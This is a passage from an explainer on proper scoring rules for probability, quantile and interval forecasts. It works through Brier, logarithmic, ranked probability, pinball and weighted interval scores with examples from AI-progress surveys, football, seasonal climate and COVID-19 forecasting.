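Published scores often use other scales. The mathematician Niall MacKay halves the Brier score and reverses its sign, many football papers halve the ranked probability score, and some authors take logarithms to base 2, which turns a logarithmic score of 1.20 into 1.74.

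### Why honesty pays under all three

Suppose a forecaster believes $q_1, q_2, q_3$ and reports $p_1, p_2, p_3$. As with the yes-or-no forecast of a blocked AI release, the expected squared gap for any one scenario is smallest when the report is honest:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(p_i-o_i)^2=(p_i-q_i)^2+q_i(1-q_i).$$

The Brier score adds this expression over all three scenarios. The ranked probability score adds it over only the slow and rapid scenarios. That is enough to encourage honest reporting of all three probabilities, because they sum to 1 and the slow and rapid probabilities therefore determine the middle one.

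Under the logarithmic score, reporting $p$ instead of $q$ raises the expected loss by $\sum q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$. Since $\ln x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$, this sum is never negative and is zero only if $p=q$.

Exaggerating confidence can greatly increase a forecaster's expected loss. Someone who shares the economists' beliefs (38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%) but assigns 100% to the moderate scenario raises their expected loss from 0.61 to 1.05 under the Brier score, and from 0.36 to 0.53 under the ranked probability score. Under the logarithmic score, their expected loss becomes infinite.

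### Giving zero to the scenario that happened

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 0% probability gets an infinite logarithmic score if it happens, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. The other two scores never exceed 2 with three scenarios.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends the infinite penalty with the case of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. MacKay also mentions a usual precaution, Cromwell's rule, which is never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In a survey that only accepts whole percentages, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 0.4% chance may well round it to 0.

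Very small probabilities are a problem for the logarithmic score even when they are not zero. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats an old criticism that this score is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in a forecast. Cutting the probability given to the scenario that happened from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.30 to the loss, as much as cutting it from 100% to 10%.

Greenberg wants bounded scores for this reason. Suppose one forecaster gives the right scenario 70% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth, while another gives it 40% every time, and both split the remaining probability evenly between the other two scenarios. The second forecaster has the better (lower) average logarithmic score, 0.92 against 1.01, but the first has the better average Brier score, 0.27 against 0.54.

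Whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score is fairer depends on how small probabilities will be used. If rapid progress would call for expensive precautions, the difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of it matters a great deal, but the Brier score barely changes (1.47 against 1.50 if rapid progress happens). A reasonable compromise is to use the logarithmic score and refuse any probability below 1%, which caps the loss at 4.61. A bad miss then still gets a large penalty, but it cannot outweigh all of a forecaster's other results.

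Both scores have long been in everyday use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### Counting only the probability of what happened

Statisticians call a score local if it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. MacKay illustrates the appeal of local scores with an imaginary match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given a Brazil win, a draw and a Ghana win probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gave the actual result a higher probability, yet has the worse Brier score (0.405 against 0.38), because the Brier score penalizes putting 45% on one wrong result more than spreading 50% over two. MacKay finds it "rather unfair" to score the probabilities of things that did not happen.

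The logarithmic score puts the second forecaster ahead, 0.60 to 0.69 (lower is better). The ranked probability score also puts the second forecaster ahead, 0.20 to 0.29, even though it is not local, meaning that it also depends on the probabilities given to scenarios that did not occur. In this case it leaves out the probability of the middle scenario, which is where the second forecaster put all of the misplaced probability.

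With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only one that is both proper and local, apart from changes of scale. Suppose a score charges $s(p)$ when the forecaster gave probability $p$ to what happened. Honest reporting can only be optimal if moving a sliver of probability from one scenario to another leaves the expected loss unchanged, which requires

$$q_1 s'(q_1)=q_2 s'(q_2)=q_3 s'(q_3).$$

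This condition must hold for every set of beliefs, so $x\,s'(x)$ must be the same constant for all $x$, which makes $s(x)$ a multiple of $-\ln x$ plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition only relates $s'(x)$ to $s'(1-x)$, so squared error also satisfies it.

The logarithmic score gives the same total whether organisers score a question in one go or in stages, which explains the tie between A and B. Suppose the first stage is whether progress was at least moderate. A put 90% on that and loses 0.11, while B put 40% on it and loses 0.92. The second stage is whether progress was rapid, given that it was at least moderate. A's probabilities imply one chance in three, for a loss of 1.10, and B's imply three in four, for a loss of 0.29. Each total is 1.20, allowing for rounding. B lost more in the first stage by expecting slow progress, but made up the difference exactly in the second by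 expecting that any faster progress would probably be rapid.

Some readers will find that a fair accounting. Others will say that B expected slow progress and got lucky on a detail.

### The dispute in football

A football match also has three ordered results. A home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, because visitors who are one goal behind need one goal to draw and two to win. In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, Constantinou and Fenton reviewed nine earlier studies that scored football forecasts and found that none had used a score that accounts for this order.

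To show what those scores missed, they invented five matches, each with two competing forecasts and a result, and judged which forecast was better. In the fourth match, both forecasts give the home team a 60% chance of winning, and it wins. The first puts 30% on a draw and 10% on an away win, and the second puts 10% on a draw and 30% on an away win. This is the same comparison as A and B, with the order of the outcomes reversed. Both forecasts get a Brier score of 0.26 and a logarithmic score of 0.51, but the ranked probability score is 0.17 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

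Constantinou and Fenton expect people to argue about the fifth match. One forecast is 50% home win, 45% draw and 5% away win, the other is 55%, 10% and 35%, and the home team wins. The second forecast gave the actual result a higher probability and has the better logarithmic and Brier scores. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first, which has the better ranked probability score (0.25 against 0.33, where lower is better). They reason that a gambler may want to bet that the home team will not lose, an outcome to which the first forecast gave 95% and the second only 65%. The ranked probability score agreed with their judgement in all five matches, and every score from the earlier studies failed on the last two.

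Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejected Constantinou and Fenton's method as well as their conclusion, because one result cannot show which forecast was better. In the first of their five matches, one forecaster is certain of a home win, another gives it 90% with 10% on a draw, and the home team wins. Constantinou and Fenton judge the first forecast better, but if the true chance of a home win was 90%, the second was exactly right. For the gambler, Wheatcroft proposes scoring "home team does not lose" separately, as a yes-or-no forecast.

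Wheatcroft then tested the scores by simulation. In the first experiment, a computer generated each result by picking one of a match's two forecasts at random and drawing from it. One imaginary forecaster always reported the forecast that had produced the result, and a rival always reported the other. Wheatcroft measured how often each score gave the better forecaster the lower average loss after a given number of matches. For the fifth match, the logarithmic score did best at nearly every number of matches. For the fourth, the logarithmic and Brier scores did about equally well, while the ranked probability score did worse and improved little with more matches.

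The second experiment used bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches, converted to probabilities. Wheatcroft treated one match's probabilities as the truth, drew a result from them, and paired them with a similar but wrong set from another match. "Similar" meant that the three probabilities differed by less than 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points on average. At the two smallest limits, the logarithmic score identified the true set most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked probability score. At the two largest limits, the logarithmic score generally stayed significantly ahead, and the other two performed similarly.

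(The formula for the ranked probability score printed in Wheatcroft's 2019 paper squares the gaps before accumulating them, which gives a different score. The verdicts it reports for the fifth match fit the correct formula, so this looks like a misprint, but nobody should copy it.)

The fourth match shows why the ranked probability score was slow. In Wheatcroft's version, both forecasts give the home team a 60% chance of winning. The first gives 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, and the second swaps those two numbers. A home win is equally likely under either forecast, so it is no evidence for one over the other. The ranked probability score still scores the first forecast 0.04 better at every home win, even when the second gives the true probabilities, so in 60% of matches it adds something irrelevant to the comparison.

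The same reasoning applies to A and B. If one of them had exactly the right probabilities, the arrival of rapid progress does not show which one, because both gave it 30%.

That argument is strong if the aim is to find a forecaster whose probabilities are true, but weaker for AI scenarios, where probably neither forecaster's probabilities are true. Wheatcroft left the question of which imperfect forecasts to prefer largely to future work. When both forecasters are wrong, the order of the scenarios gives some information about whose mistake was larger. A world that reached rapid progress by 2030 was probably never close to slow progress, so A's 60% on moderate was likely a smaller mistake than B's 60% on slow. A's forecast was also more useful beforehand, because a government relying on it would have put a 90% chance on at least moderate progress, compared with 40% for a government relying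 on B's.

With only three scenarios, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wheatcroft's remedy for the gambler was to score the yes-or-no question separately, and the ranked probability score is exactly the sum of two such scores. An organiser can publish both alongside the logarithmic score, so that readers who care only about the chance of rapid progress can look at the score for that question alone.

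*Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) says that sensitivity to distance is still debated and advises choosing a score that fits the purpose of the forecast. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) treats this sensitivity as essential in medicine, where doctors grade the severity of disease from images.

#### Order without distance

The ranked probability score assumes that categories have an order but doesn't account for the distances between them. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives bond ratings as an example of categories that people can rank without being able to say how far apart they are. The same is true of AI scenarios, and the steps between them are probably unequal. In LEAP's descriptions of research, the step from slow to moderate looks smaller than the step from moderate to rapid,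 yet the score weights both equally.

An organiser who thinks the upper step matters more can give the two squared terms different weights, for example 1 for slow and 3 for rapid. The score stays strictly proper as long as both weights are positive, because a forecaster who reports honestly expects the smallest value of each term. The organiser has to publish the weights before anyone forecasts.

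Some scenarios, such as the UK government's Slow Burn and Open Frontier, cannot be ordered along a single scale. The Brier and logarithmic scores still work for these because they ignore order. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs strictly proper scores for categories linked in any pattern, so that a near miss earns credit only if the organiser has linked the two categories.

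### Seasonal forecasts and the pull of the middle

Climate forecasters have scored three ordered outcomes for decades. In 1997, the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University began giving probabilities that a coming season's rainfall and temperature would be below, near or above normal. It set the boundaries so that each category had covered a third of the years in a 30-year reference period. Equal probabilities are therefore a natural baseline for these forecasts, because someone who knew only the past would give them. For AI scenarios, equal probabilities are only a convention, because nobody drew the lines between slow, moderate and rapid so that each had a one-in-three chance. Forecasters who draw their own lines can also make the baseline easier to beat.

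Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, measured the forecasts mainly with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's ranked probability score to the baseline's, so a positive score means the forecaster beat the baseline. For rainfall half a month ahead, the worldwide average was only 0.006, but when they shuffled the years 5,000 times, no shuffle scored as high. One reason the average was so low is that IRI departed from equal probabilities for rainfall on only 28% of the land area, compared with 64% for temperature.

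They also reported a local measure, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to what happened. It carries the same information as the average logarithmic score but is easier to explain. A and B both score 0.30, against 0.33 for the baseline. IRI's *Seasonal Climate Hindcast Verifications* still relies on the ranked probability skill score.

Averaging that skill score across AI forecasts can give people a reason to misreport their beliefs. The baseline's ranked probability score is 0.56 if progress is slow or rapid, but only 0.22 if it is moderate. If an organiser computes the ratio for each question and averages the ratios, a good forecast on a "moderate" question counts two and a half times as much as on the others, and the average is no longer proper. Someone who believes 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% would maximise their expected skill by reporting about 23%, 69% and 8%, which raises it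 from 0.14 to 0.23. MacKay warns of a similar fault in Brier skill scores measured against unequal baselines. Subtracting the baseline's loss instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because the forecaster's report does not affect the amount subtracted. A then beats the baseline by 0.06, and B trails it by 0.29.

Forecasters can drift towards the middle without any such incentive. Since 1998, national forecasters in East Africa have met before each rainy season at the Greater Horn of Africa Climate Outlook Forum to agree on one map of probabilities. Walker, Birch and colleagues (2019), in *Skill of dynamical and GHACOF consensus seasonal forecasts of East African rainfall*, found that "near normal" had the highest probability in over 70% of the forecasts for the October–December rains and over 80% of those for March–May. Near normal is defined as the middle third of past years, so it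 could not plausibly have been the most likely outcome nearly that often. An earlier review of ten years of forecasts, which Walker and colleagues cite, found the same bias in the West and southern African forums and described it as hedging.

Thomson and Hansen, in *Flexible forecasting's impact on the GHACOF*, blame the consensus process, which makes neutral forecasts more likely. When some forecasters expect a wet season and others a dry one, they can all agree on "near normal", even though their disagreement is a reason to put more probability on the two extremes. IRI's forecasters had a milder bias. They tended to tone down strong signals by moving all three probabilities back towards a third, rather than by putting too much probability on the middle category.

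Of the three scores, the ranked probability score penalizes overweighting the middle category least. If a forecaster thinks all three categories equally likely but reports 25%, 50% and 25%, the expected loss rises by about 3% under the ranked probability score, 5% under the logarithmic score and 6% under the Brier score. These penalties are too small to deter the habit much, and the bias is easier to see by counting how often the middle category occurs when forecasters give it, say, 50%.

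The East African forum has since changed its method. By 2026 its organiser, the regional climate centre ICPAC, was combining forecasts from seven global centres using an objective procedure with three calibration techniques (ICPAC, *GHACOF74 Final Technical Statement*, 2026). Climate forecasters could identify their pull towards the middle category because they had years of seasonal results and had tied that category to past data. The economists' 47.4% for moderate AI progress may reflect the same pull or a considered judgement, and one outcome in 2030 will not be enough to tell which.

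## Scoring low, central and high numbers

When a forecaster gives a low, a central and a high number, a score can take account of how far the outcome lies from each. The usual method scores each number separately as a quantile. Scores for whole ranges are sums of these separate scores, so it helps to understand the score for one quantile first.

The LEAP forecast of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 provides realistic figures. Murphy and colleagues report a 25% quantile of 9%, a median of 18% and a 75% quantile of 28%. Each figure is the median of the experts' answers at that level, so the three may not match any one expert's answers, but the arithmetic is the same as for one person's forecast. The outcome will come from a later edition of a survey of American workers, or from a similar study that an expert panel picks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's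 FRED Blog shows the survey's quarterly estimate of assisted hours rising steadily.

### The pinball loss for one quantile

Call the forecast $q$, the outcome $y$ and the level of the quantile $t$, so that $t=0.25$ for the 25% quantile. The pinball loss is

$$L_t(q,y)=\begin{cases} t\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-t)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

If the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is $t$ times the shortfall. If it is below, the loss is $1-t$ times the excess. For the LEAP figures and two possible outcomes, this gives:

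| | Outcome 20% | Outcome 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% quantile (9) | 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 | 0.25 × 31 = 7.75 |
| 50% quantile (18) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 22 = 11 |
| 75% quantile (28) | 0.25 × 8 = 2 | 0.75 × 12 = 9 |
| Sum | 5.75 | 27.75 |

At the 25% quantile, a forecast one point too high gets three times the penalty of a forecast one point too low. A forecaster who gives 9% as that quantile is saying that the outcome is three times as likely to be above 9% as below it, so the penalty for each point above it should be smaller.

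These unequal charges are what make honesty pay. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome below $q$, and suppose they raise the report by a tiny amount $\delta$. If the outcome is above $q$, the loss falls by $t\delta$. If it is below, the loss rises by $(1-t)\delta$. The expected change is

$$(1-t)\,\delta\,F(q)-t\,\delta\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)=\delta\,\bigl(F(q)-t\bigr).$$

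This is negative as long as $F(q)$ is less than $t$, so the forecaster should keep raising the report until $F(q)=t$, which is by definition the $t$ quantile. Suppose a forecaster puts a 25% chance on an outcome below 9% and a one-in-three chance on an outcome below 12%. If they report 12% instead of 9%, the last small step up, of size $\delta$, raises their expected loss by $(0.333-0.25)\,\delta$, so 12% is too high.

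Scoring the 25% quantile by squared error, as a yes-or-no forecast that "there is a 25% chance that the outcome falls below this number", rewards dishonest answers. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. Anyone who answers "0% of work hours" gets a loss of 0.0625 for certain, because the outcome can't fall below that number. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) shows that, in general, if the organiser fixes the probability and lets the forecaster choose the number, a score for probabilities drives the answer to one end of the scale. The pinball loss avoids this problem because it depends on how far the outcome is from the forecaster's number.

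LEAP scores its quantile questions by pinball loss, which Murphy and colleagues call the S-score. They discard answers whose quantiles are out of order, such as a 25% quantile above the 50% one. They also correct some impossible answers. For example, forecasters predicted the best result an AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Models had already reached 19%, so the organisers raised any lower answer to 19%. This cannot worsen a forecaster's score, because the outcome must be at least 19% and the corrected answer is therefore closer to it.

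### The interval score for a range

To score the low and high numbers together, an organiser can use the interval score. It applies to a central range, one that leaves equal probability below and above. If the stated coverage is $1-a$, the ends $l$ and $u$ are the $a/2$ and $1-a/2$ quantiles, and the score is

$$\text{IS}_a=(u-l)+\frac{2}{a}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome misses the range}).$$

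The LEAP range from 9% to 28% has a coverage of 50%, so $a=0.5$ and each percentage point by which the outcome misses the range adds 4 to the score. If the outcome is 40%, it misses by 12 points, and the score is the range's width of 19 plus 4 × 12, which is 67. If the outcome is 20%, it lies inside the range, so the score is just the width, 19.

The penalty for a miss grows with the stated coverage, from 4 per point outside a 50% range to 10 for an 80% range and 100 for a 98% range. If the forecaster had given 9–28% as an 80% range, its interval score for the outcome of 40% would have been 19 + 10 × 12 = 139. The interval score can't be calculated without a stated probability, so ranges that lack one need other methods.

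The interval score contains nothing that the pinball loss does not. Suppose the outcome is inside the range. The lower end then has a pinball loss of $(a/2)(y-l)$ and the upper end one of $(a/2)(u-y)$. They add up to $(a/2)(u-l)$, and multiplying by $2/a$ gives the width. If the outcome is above the range, the sum is

$$\frac a2(y-l)+\Bigl(1-\frac a2\Bigr)(y-u)=\frac a2(u-l)+(y-u),$$

and multiplying by $2/a$ gives the width plus $2/a$ times the miss. The case below the range works the same way. With the LEAP figures, 4 × (7.75 + 9) = 67 and 4 × (2.75 + 2) = 19. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, use this identity to show that the interval score rewards honest ranges: each of the two losses is smallest, on average, at the true quantile, so their sum is too.

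A wider range is sometimes the better forecast. Murphy and colleagues also combined all their experts' distributions into one pooled distribution, whose middle half runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. It is wider because it includes the disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. At an outcome of 20%, the pooled range scores 27.3 and loses to the range of medians, which scores 19. At 40%, it scores 27.3 + 4 × 5.4 = 48.9 and beats 67. The pooled range wins only if the share ends up above about 30%. (A forecaster might wonder whether to move the ends on purpose. That question has a section of its own, but the derivation above already shows that moving them away from what one believes does not help on average.)

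### Bringing back the central number

The interval score doesn't depend on the central number. A forecaster who gives a range of 9% to 28% would get the same score with a median of 10% or 27%. The score is also the same whether the outcome is 10% or 27%, since both lie inside the range.

The weighted interval score repairs this by adding the error of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for a median $m$ and any number $K$ of ranges:

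$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Bigl(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{a_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{a_k}\Bigr).$$

A forecast of three numbers has one range, so $K=1$. For the LEAP figures, the weighted interval score is (0.5 × 22 + 0.25 × 67) / 1.5 = 18.5 if the outcome is 40%, and 3.83 if it is 20%. Bracher and colleagues prove that this score is always twice the average pinball loss of all the quantiles. For the 40% outcome, the three pinball losses sum to 27.75, and 2 × 27.75 / 3 = 18.5. An organiser who has already worked out the pinball losses can therefore double their average to get the score.

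Because of the factor of two, a forecast of a single number with no range scores its absolute error, so the weighted interval score can be read in percentage points, dollars or whatever unit the question uses. If the outcome were 40%, a forecast of only "18%" would score 22, worse than the 18.5 for the forecast with a range. If the outcome were exactly 18%, the single number would score 0 and the forecast with a range would score 3.17.

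(Anyone copying the formula should check its version. An early draft by Bracher and colleagues divided by $K+1$ and gave the median double weight. They changed it because it did not quite equal the average of the pinball losses. With 23 quantiles the two versions barely differ, but with three numbers the early one gives 19.4 instead of 18.5.)

#### From three quantiles to a whole distribution

With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score. If $F(x)$ is the forecaster's probability of an outcome no higher than $x$, that score is

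$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the outcome is no higher than $x$ and 0 otherwise. It does for numbers what the ranked probability score does for ordered scenarios, except that it adds up a yes-or-no question at every value on the scale instead of just two.

When the outcome is unsurprising, the weighted interval score from three quantiles is fairly close to the continuous ranked probability score of the full distribution. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the share of assisted hours form a bell curve centred on 18%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the outcome is 18%, their continuous ranked probability score is 2.34, and the weighted interval score from their three quartiles is 2.25. If the outcome is 48%, the scores are 24.4 and 27.8. The weighted interval score is too harsh there because it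 doesn't reflect what the forecaster believed beyond the upper quartile.

Scoring a 75% quantile ignores how forecasters spread probability above it, which is a weakness for questions about rapid AI progress. Two experts may both name 28% as their 75% quantile, while one thinks a share above 50% is almost impossible and the other gives it a 20% chance. Both get the same score for that quantile whatever happens. The survey of economists on growth did better by asking for 10% and 90% quantiles, and an organiser who cares about extreme outcomes could add a 95% quantile.

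The logarithmic score would reflect the difference, but it needs the probability the forecast gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues point out that quantiles don't supply this. An analyst could interpolate between quantiles, but would have to invent the shape of the tails beyond the outermost ones, and the tails strongly affect this score.

The logarithmic score and the weighted interval score can disagree even where both are available. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds a region will need. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The actual number is 190, far above both. The logarithmic score slightly favours F, because its slightly heavier tails made 190 more probable. The weighted interval score favours G by 88.9 to 105.3 (lower is better), according to a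 published *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was the more useful forecast, though neither was much good. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single badly wrong forecast would be very harmful.

#### A good score with the wrong coverage

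The interval score is width plus penalties, so organisers can report the parts separately. Bracher and colleagues did this for two statistical models of the 2016–17 US flu season. The models' ranges were about equally wide, but outcomes fell outside one model's ranges more often, so its penalties were larger. Its average weighted interval score was 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for the other model. On coverage alone, though, the model with the worse score looks closer to the 80% target, because its 80% ranges contained 88% of the outcomes and the other model's contained 100%.

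Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that for any set of past outcomes and any forecasts with perfect coverage of them, other forecasts exist with a lower pinball loss and worse coverage. They are concerned with machine-learning models that fit past data too closely, which a human forecaster who doesn't yet know the outcomes can't do deliberately. Still, a low pinball loss doesn't prove that someone's 50% ranges contain half the outcomes, so it is worth publishing coverage beside the score. Allen and colleagues add that overall coverage is a weak check, because ranges that are too high in some situations and too low in others can contain the right share of outcomes in total.

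### When the interval score is the only choice

Many other scores also reward honest ranges. An organiser could apply any increasing function, such as a logarithm or a square root, to the ends and the outcome, and then use the pinball loss. The function and the weight could differ between the two ends. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) note that essentially all suitable scores for central ranges (which they call equal-tailed intervals) have this form, and ask what would single out the interval score.

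Their theorem starts from properties that an organiser might want anyway:

- Adding the same number to the range and the outcome leaves the score unchanged.
- Multiplying the range and the outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Reversing the signs of the range and the outcome leaves the score unchanged.

A score of the general form that has the last property and either of the other two must be the interval score, apart from a constant multiple or an added term that the forecaster can't influence. (The multiplication route also requires the score to vary smoothly with the ends.)

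If the LEAP question had asked about hours that AI will *not* assist, the forecaster's range would have been 72–91% and the outcome 60%, for the same score as before, 19 + 4 × 12 = 67. Likewise, converting an AI investment question from dollars to euros multiplies everyone's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The theorem covers only central ranges. If a survey asks for "a range you are 50% sure of", there are many honest answers, and a natural one is the narrowest. Imagine someone who expects few deaths from AI incidents next year, with zero the most likely number, larger numbers steadily less likely and an average of 10. Their quartiles are 2.9 and 13.9, but the narrowest range with a 50% chance of containing the outcome is 0 to 6.9. Under the interval score, they should expect 22.5 for the quartiles and 26.9 for the narrowest range, so they should expect a worse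 score if they honestly answer with the narrowest range. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, under broad conditions, the narrowest range is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule makes it the unique best report. Surveys should therefore ask for the 25% and 75% quantiles by name.

Brehmer and Gneiting conclude that their results support the scoring methods large forecasting competitions already use. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 averaged pinball losses over the 1st to 99th percentiles, which equals half the weighted interval score. The M4 competition of 2018, in which forecasters predicted 100,000 data series, used a rescaled interval score. Its successor, M5, used a weighted and rescaled pinball loss on the median and four ranges.

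Epidemiologists are the heaviest users of the weighted interval score. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions from many teams, asked for 23 quantiles per forecast and scored them this way. Hubs for Europe and for Germany and Poland followed, as did FluSight, the US flu forecasting project. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the field's "de facto standard". It also works for forecasts made by people rather than models, as in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*.

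Comparing published figures from these sources takes some care, because they differ by factors of two, in rescaling and in the number of quantiles.

### Natural numbers or logarithms

The first property above suits many AI quantities less well, because it treats a forecast of 2 when the outcome is 4 the same as a forecast of 200 when the outcome is 202. For something that doubles every few months, the first forecast is badly wrong and the second is very accurate.

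Suppose a forecaster's median prediction is that the longest software task an AI system can complete will take a person 4 hours at the end of one year, 16 hours a year later and 64 hours the year after. The outcomes are 8, 32 and 128 hours. Each forecast was half the outcome, but the pinball losses are 2, 8 and 32. The last year accounts for 76% of the total loss, so a forecaster who got that year right would win almost regardless of their other two forecasts.

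Pinball losses also can't be compared directly across questions, because they depend on each question's units and scale. LEAP's quantiles for global private investment in AI in 2030 were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. If the outcome were $500 billion, the pinball losses would add up to 276, about ten times the 27.75 for work hours at an outcome of 40%. If the question were stated in millions, the total would be about ten thousand times as large as the one for work hours. Murphy and colleagues plan to correct for this by normalising scores across questions, but left the exact method for later updates.

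The other common answer is to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that the score then measures relative error, at least approximately, and also how well the forecaster judged the growth rate. With logarithms, each of the three years in the software example contributes the same loss, 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35.

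Scoring forecasts in ordinary units, such as dollars, penalizes overestimating an exponential growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Global private investment in AI was $130 billion in 2024. Suppose it grows by 20% a year and reaches $388 billion in 2030. A forecaster who assumed 10% growth would have predicted $230 billion and missed by $158 billion. A forecaster who assumed 30% growth would have predicted $627 billion and missed by $239 billion, though both misjudged the growth rate by ten points. In natural logarithms, the misses are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48.

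#### Honest either way, with different winners

Quantile scores stay proper when applied to logarithms, because taking logarithms preserves order. If the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below 9, its logarithm has a 25% chance of falling below the logarithm of 9. Kiefer's proof covers any increasing function $s$. The condition for the best report becomes $s'(q)\,(F(q)-t)=0$, and since $s'(q)$ is positive, the solution is still $F(q)=t$.

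But the scale can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose forecaster C gives the LEAP figures for work hours, a bolder forecaster D gives 15%, 30% and 50%, and the outcome is 25%.

| | Pinball losses, percentage points | Pinball losses, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| C (9, 18, 28) | 4 + 3.5 + 0.75 = 8.25 | 0.26 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.45 |
| D (15, 30, 50) | 2.5 + 2.5 + 6.25 = 11.25 | 0.13 + 0.09 + 0.17 = 0.39 |

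C scores better in percentage points, mostly because D's high figure was 25 points above the outcome. D scores better in logarithms, because its high figure was too large by a factor of 2, while C's low figure was too small by a factor of 2.8.

When Bosse and colleagues rescored the European COVID-19 hub's forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of models changed. Models that had missed the start of a wave scored worse than before, and models that had failed to predict the fall after a peak were penalised less. For AI, scoring on a logarithmic scale would similarly penalise forecasters more for missing an acceleration.

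Bracher and colleagues argue for scoring in ordinary units, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalised more than forecasting 2 when 4 die. That seems right for deaths, money stolen by cybercriminals and anything else where each unit of harm counts the same. Logarithms are better for measures of capability, computing power or investment, where the dispute is mostly about growth rates. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, as *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* does for England's COVID-19 projections. If there are prizes, the organiser has to announce beforehand which score decides them.

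It is safe to transform the forecast and the outcome before scoring, but not to divide the finished score by the outcome to get a percentage error. That division makes errors look smaller when the outcome is large, so a forecaster gains by aiming low. For example, if a forecaster thinks 10, 20 and 40 are equally likely, reporting the median of 20 gives an expected percentage error of 50%, while reporting 10 gives 42%.

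Taking logarithms is also unsafe for questions that ask for an average. Under the squared error that LEAP uses for single-number forecasts, someone who thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely should answer 25%. If the organiser instead squared the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, the best answer would be 20%.

### Counts with many zeros

Zero has no logarithm, and zero is a likely answer to some AI questions, such as how many deaths a particular kind of AI system will cause next year. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logarithms. Adding 1 makes the step from zero deaths to one count as much as the step from one to three. Adding 0.01 makes the step from zero to one count about as much as the step from one to a hundred, so the whole ranking might depend on whether a single death occurred. Taking square roots instead of logarithms requires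 no added number, and Bosse and colleagues note that it suits counts of independent events, whose variance is about equal to their average.

Quantiles can also fail to distinguish between very different forecasts, whatever the scale. If a forecaster sees an 80% chance of no deaths, their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are all zero, as are those of a forecaster who sees a 99% chance. If three people die, both get pinball losses of 0.75 + 1.5 + 2.25 = 4.5, even though the first gave a 20% chance of at least one death and the second only 1%. The organiser could ask for the probability of at least one death and score it by squared error, or ask for a 95% quantile as well.

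Coverage is also misleading for small counts. The first forecaster's 50% range runs from zero to zero and will contain the outcome 80% of the time, although nothing is wrong with it. Brehmer and Gneiting give a similar case in which the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four 80% ranges are then correct: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. They contain the outcome between 80% and 100% of the time. All four have an expected interval score of 3, but three would fail a coverage check.

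### Dates that have not arrived

Some forecasts give an early, a central and a late date for an event that may be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 for artificial general intelligence. Organisers who want scores sooner may be tempted to score only forecasts of events that have already happened.

Scoring only the events that have already happened is a mistake, because it rewards people for expecting everything soon. For example, the median expert's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for when a government would restrict an AI release were 2028, 2030 and 2034. Suppose the organisers will score this question at the end of 2030, and only if the event has happened by then. A forecaster with these quantiles sees a 50% chance that their answer will be scored, and half of that probability falls in 2028 or earlier. Their best central date to submit is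 therefore 2028, even though their actual median is 2030.

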